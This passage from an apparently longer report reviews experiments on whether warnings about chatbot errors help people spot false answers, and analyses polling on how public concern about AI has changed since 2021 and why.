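The most encouraging result comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They gave 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third an obvious one. For one question, the true answer said a color was white, the subtle fabrication said it was pale violet, and the obvious one said it was neon green and called this a secret of the world's space agencies. About half of the participants saw a warning, modeled on ChatGPT's, with every answer. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

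| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Judged inaccurate, no warning | Judged inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and did not change ratings of true ones, so it helped people tell them apart. But the effect was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications. They were also no less likely to share false answers. The conditions favored the warning, because two thirds of the answers were false and the participants' only task was to judge accuracy.

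Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings and other changes to a chatbot's advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, some saw a version that only hinted at the answer, and a control group saw it unaltered.

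All three changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. The disclaimer did help people follow good advice and reject bad advice on the logic questions, but not with the jars. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI.

A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how medical students responded to its advice. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other that was attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. They may already have been too skeptical for a warning to matter, since they gave the advice about half the weight that people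 gave advisers in earlier research. The result is also too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial tested whether a warning made students more cautious, not whether it helped them recognize bad advice.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source in advance lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that AI had written.

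Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pataranutaporn, who worked on the experiment with 300 people, as saying that dropping disclaimers makes users worry less about false medical advice and increases use. He may well be right about use, but given the review's findings, the disclaimers that companies recently dropped probably did little to help people identify wrong answers.

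More specific help, such as links to sources, seems to work better. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also covered in the review, links reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong ones. But links make checking easier only for people who open them, and few users of Google's AI summaries do.

Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. A news story about invented court cases could work the same way if readers learned from it to look up a chatbot's citations. Nobody seems to have tested that directly. According to Blanchard and colleagues, none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content, so it isn't known whether people who have heard that chatbots invent citations check citations more carefully than summaries.

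## American opinion of AI and the news about it

Most AI failures that made the news embarrassed one product or one company, but over the same years Americans grew warier of AI as a whole. Polls are consistent with the failures having increased that wariness in 2023, but provide little evidence that they did so afterwards.

### Most of the rise came in 2023

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The results below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last column adds some of the AI failures that made news between surveys.

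| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Failures since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Bard's advertisement, the invented cases in *Mata* |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Cruise's collision, glue on pizza |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Apple's false BBC headline, the invented summer books |
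| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Google's liver-test summaries |

Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly changed since. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rise came as many Americans were first hearing about chatbots.

Two famous AI failures made the news in that period, but so did much graver warnings about AI. The *Mata* story reached the national press at the end of May 2023. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood's writers were also on strike, partly over studios' use of AI. A poll taken that August can't show which of these events people were reacting to.

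From 2024 on, the timing is evidence against failures as a main cause. People around the world laughed at the glue recipe, but the share of Americans concerned about AI stayed between 50% and 52%.

The later failures may still have had an effect that something else, such as growing chatbot use, canceled out. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 whether they ever use one. The real increase may be larger, because the 2026 question leaves out people who tried one and stopped. If using chatbots reassures people, this growth could have offset worry caused by bad news. But any reassurance has limits, since 40% of adults in the 2026 survey expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one.

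### The same jump in other countries

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share who said yes rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stood at 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The list of countries changed over the years, but the jump was close in size and timing to the one Pew found.

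A cause specific to the United States is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in American concern. ChatGPT and the arguments about its dangers reached all 30 countries, while the case of two lawyers in a New York court probably did not unsettle people across them.

Despite this nervousness, the share of respondents in the same surveys who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks grew from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025.

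Public trust varies between countries much more than the reliability of AI products plausibly does, since people in most of them can use the same leading chatbots. In 2025, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% and only 31% of Americans, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The share was 46% in Australia and 48% in the Netherlands, which both had national scandals over automated benefit decisions. Both figures are higher than Canada's 40% and Britain's 39%, and the Dutch figure is almost the same as the 49% in neighboring Belgium and Germany. The Dutch might have trusted their government more without the scandal, but there is no obvious sign of that in these figures.

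### Younger adults and jobs

Overall concern about AI in Pew Research Center's surveys has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen sharply among young adults and fallen sharply among people aged 50 to 64. Pew also asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
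|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

The four age groups rank in the same order for growth in expectations of job losses and growth in concern about AI. Both grew most among adults under 30. Expectations of job losses grew least among those aged 50 to 64, whose concern about AI fell. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, and people who become more concerned about AI for some other reason may then expect more job losses.

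Still, jobs explain the pattern better than publicized failures do. People of every age could see the news about Apple's false headline or the invented books, so it is hard to see why it would alarm 25-year-olds and leave 55-year-olds calmer than before. People starting a career have more to lose from automation than people nearing the end of one, and recent job cuts have given them more reason to worry. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions in one day in April 2026 and that both cited their investment in AI.

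Some young adults may also have become more concerned because they caught chatbots making mistakes. Younger adults use chatbots more than older ones, so they have presumably caught more mistakes. Pew's published tables don't show whether the young people who became more concerned were the ones who had caught mistakes.

### Privacy, pace, companies and government

Several of the public's other complaints would remain even if AI never made a mistake. In the February 2026 survey, 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. A chatbot that answered every question correctly could still pass on private data or put its user out of work.

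In Pew's surveys, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, both in August 2024 and in February 2026, after Apple's headline, the liver tests and hundreds of new court cases. Publicized failures might have been expected to reduce confidence in companies, because many involved a product that its maker could have tested better. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extends to the executives who promote AI, but Pew's figures suggest that Americans felt this way before most of the failures.

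Confidence in government changed along party lines. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to effectively regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two surveys. An AI failure is unlikely to reassure one party and alarm the other, so changes in this figure are weak evidence about the technology.

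### How many people doubt the answers

In November 2025, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults directly how much they trusted the information AI provides. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% trusted it a lot, 45% somewhat, 31% not much and 19% not at all. Pew had found similar results earlier when it asked about AI search summaries. NORC has asked its question only once, so the answers can't show whether trust has risen or fallen.

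NORC also asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years, so its data can show how closely the two opinions are correlated.

| Trust in AI's information | Share of adults | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| Not much | 31% | 25% | 67% |
| None | 19% | 5% | 74% |

People who distrust AI's information are much more pessimistic about society, but more than a third of the pessimists have at least some trust in what AI tells them. If everyone who distrusts AI's information came to trust it and adopted the outlook of people who already do, the share expecting a worse society would still be 39%, down from 54%.

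Even that calculation favors accuracy as an explanation, because it assumes that distrust of the answers causes the pessimism. Someone who dislikes AI for taking jobs may distrust its answers for that reason. On the other hand, the calculation would miss the effect of news of a failure that makes people fear for society without changing how they rate a chatbot's answers, as a story about officials who wrongly cut off benefits might.

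Trust in AI rises steeply with use. Eighty percent of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. That may be right, but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it and to keep using it.

### Why people avoid chatbots

If publicized errors discourage people from using chatbots, some of those people should be among the 51% of adults who don't use them. Pew Research Center (2026) asked these non-users how much each of five possible reasons applied to them.

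| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

About three quarters of non-users cite inaccuracy as at least a minor reason for not using the product. Roughly 23% of all adults are non-users who call it a major reason.

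The 23% is still an upper limit on how many people have avoided chatbots because of errors. Respondents could choose several reasons, and many who doubt chatbots' accuracy presumably also have no interest in them, so better accuracy would not persuade all of them to use one. Pew also supplied the reasons, and it is easy to agree with a sensible reason that someone else suggests. Pew did not ask where the doubts came from. A non-user may have read about *Mata*, tried ChatGPT in 2023 and noticed a mistake, or assumed that a machine that talks can't be trusted.

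### How much of the news is about failures

The tone of AI news doesn't reliably indicate how many failures it covers. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes the coverage as mostly neutral, but a reporter can use neutral language to describe court cases that an AI invented. An excited article about a new model may mention no failures.

Public discussion of AI seems to have changed after ChatGPT's launch. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, cite research on how early excitement about the chatbot gave way to worry about its inaccuracies, misinformation and lost jobs. This fits the jump in concern that Pew found in 2023. Because errors and job losses entered the discussion together, their effects on opinion are hard to separate.

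Incident databases give a rough count of publicized failures. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* (2026) lists the AI Index's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The 2024 total comes from the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports that people submit.

Because they depend on the press, the totals can't show how often AI fails. Charlotin's list alone has more than 600 court decisions from 2025, so the 362 incidents either omit most of the failures that judges publicly documented that year or group many of them together. The increase doesn't show that AI became less reliable either, since the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT grew 48% between early 2024 and early 2025, from 23% to 34%, and regular users may also have asked it more questions.

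The same weakness makes the totals more useful for explaining public opinion, which can respond only to failures that people hear about. Reported incidents rose 55%, but Pew's figure for concern was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. If news of failures were driving public concern, it should have risen somewhat. But a count of incidents doesn't show how many people read about each one, and one story on the evening news may affect opinion more than a hundred in the trade press.

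### Surveys that were under way when a failure broke

A sharper test would compare people who answered a survey just before a failure made news with those who answered just after, but most of the polls above are badly suited to it. Pew's surveys about AI usually last a week and NORC's last three days, so a failure would have to make news while one of them was under way.

At least one publicized AI failure occurred while Pew was surveying Americans about ChatGPT, from February 7 to March 11, 2024. On February 22, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had produced historically absurd ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. But the relevant question in Gottfried and colleagues' tables is whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and a scandal can't change whether someone has already used it.

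Pew asked its regular question about concern over AI in mid-August 2024, while people were sharing ChatGPT's miscount of the r's in "strawberry". The joke spread gradually over weeks, so there is no clear before and after to compare.

Even with perfect timing, the test could miss a modest effect. If half of the 5,000 people in a Pew survey answered before a failure and half after, concern would have to differ by about 3 points between the two groups to be distinguishable from chance. Panel members who answer on the first day may also differ from those who need reminders, which would bias the comparison.

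Daily tracking would work better. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) draws on daily surveys in more than 40 countries about whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. Analysts could check whether trust in Google dropped in the week of the liver-test story while trust in OpenAI held steady. If both dropped, readers would have generalized from one company to another, as participants did in the experiments on benefit systems. But the question is about a brand's conduct in general, so a drop might have nothing to do with accuracy.

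### Experiments with news about AI

Reading about AI may lead to distrust even when the news is good. In March and April 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani gave 1,491 Americans short extracts from news and science websites about advances in language, medicine and personal relationships. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the advance based on what they had read.

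People trusted AI less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. For comparison, the gap between readers of stories about failed algorithms and readers of stories about failed officials was usually about 0.35. So Americans can rate AI poorly without hearing of any failure.

The two larger gaps may be due more to the choice of extracts than to AI. In the language field, one group read about ChatGPT's underlying models and the other about how babies learn to speak from rhythm. In relationships, one group read about romance with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Both comparisons were between a product and a discovery, and a discovery about babies requires much less trust. In medicine, both extracts described technology for fighting cancer, which makes the comparison fairer, and the gap was smallest there.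 The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the extracts raised or lowered trust in AI.

A field experiment in February 2023 came closer to measuring whether people changed their minds. Researchers asked American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for decisions such as parole and food stamps, and then hired them. The researchers told each worker that either an algorithm or a staff member had assigned them to a task that paid either $3 or $1. Both tasks involved the same work, reading and classifying eight comments. Some workers read experts' mostly favorable comments about AI, some read mostly unfavorable ones, and the rest read comments about fashion.

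Between four and seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Those who had read favorable comments about AI supported its use in government more than those who had read about fashion. Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views, even when it had given them the worse-paid task. However, workers whose tasks the algorithm had assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort.

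This suggests that news can affect opinions about AI for days, while personal experience may not carry over to views on policy. But the workers read predictions about AI, not reports of a failure, and their bad experience was an unwelcome decision rather than an error. Only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out. People who know little about a subject should be easier to sway, and Pew's big jump came in the same months. By February 2026, 96% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, so the same comments might have less effect now.

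Other experiments confirm that framing matters. In Germany, 862 people read an article about AI in science communication, and those whose version stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose version stressed risk. In another experiment, negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation, with little difference between messages from a scientist and those from a journalist. Bad news can turn people against AI without telling them anything about its accuracy, since a data center's use of water or power is unrelated to whether a chatbot's answers are right.

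### What the data can and can't separate

Nobody can now separate the effect of failures on the 2023 rise from the effects of ChatGPT's arrival, the extinction warnings or the fear for jobs. To do that, pollsters would have had to interview the same people repeatedly that spring and ask which stories they had seen. The worldwide timing shows only that the main cause was probably not local.

The period since 2024 is more informative. More failures made the news and more Americans used chatbots. Overall concern stayed level, but it moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults. A theory based on jobs can explain that split, while a theory based on failures must also explain why the same stories affected the age groups so differently.

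American AI experts presumably hear about as many AI errors as anyone, yet in 2024 Pew surveys summarized by Stanford HAI, 73% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Knowing about AI's mistakes evidently doesn't necessarily make people pessimistic. But these experts earn their living from AI, which gives them another reason for optimism, and few were hopeful about its effect on elections (11%) or the news people get (18%).

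Failures may also have kept concern from falling. People often stop fearing new technologies as they become familiar, yet concern about AI has stayed level for the three years since 2023, even as chatbots became ordinary. A steady stream of absurd AI summaries and invented citations could be part of the reason, as could continuing layoffs. The flat trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

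### Has trust fallen as AI became more reliable?

AI has become more capable. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs, rose from 60% to nearly 100%. Reliability in ordinary use has improved less evenly. Google's search summaries and the news assistants that the BBC tested gave better answers than before, but GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its legal citations than an older model did.

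The Decoder also describes public trust as eroding, which is harder to confirm. Pew's question measures concern, and NORC's measured trust only once. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who trusted AI not to discriminate fell from 56% in 2023 to 55% in 2025, and the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their data fell from 50% to 48%. Both changes are small, and neither question is about whether AI gets facts right.

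Approval of AI could fall even if people judged the technology accurately. A model that works well is a greater threat to people worried about their jobs, so better reliability can be a good reason for more concern. For example, a young programmer who became more worried after seeing models' scores on SWE-bench would have understood those scores correctly.

Trust in the answers can also fall for good reason while the answers improve. Suppose someone believed in 2022 that a chatbot was right 95% of the time, when the true figure was 80%. By 2026, after reading about several failures, they think it is right 85% of the time, while the true figure has risen to 90%. They trust the chatbot less, but their estimate is now off by 5 points instead of 15.

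None of these polls can show miscalibration, because the pollsters didn't ask how often a chatbot is right on a specific kind of question, as Dreyfuss and Raux did for school mathematics. The 45% of Americans who told NORC they had "some trust" in AI's information may trust it too much on court cases and too little on arithmetic.
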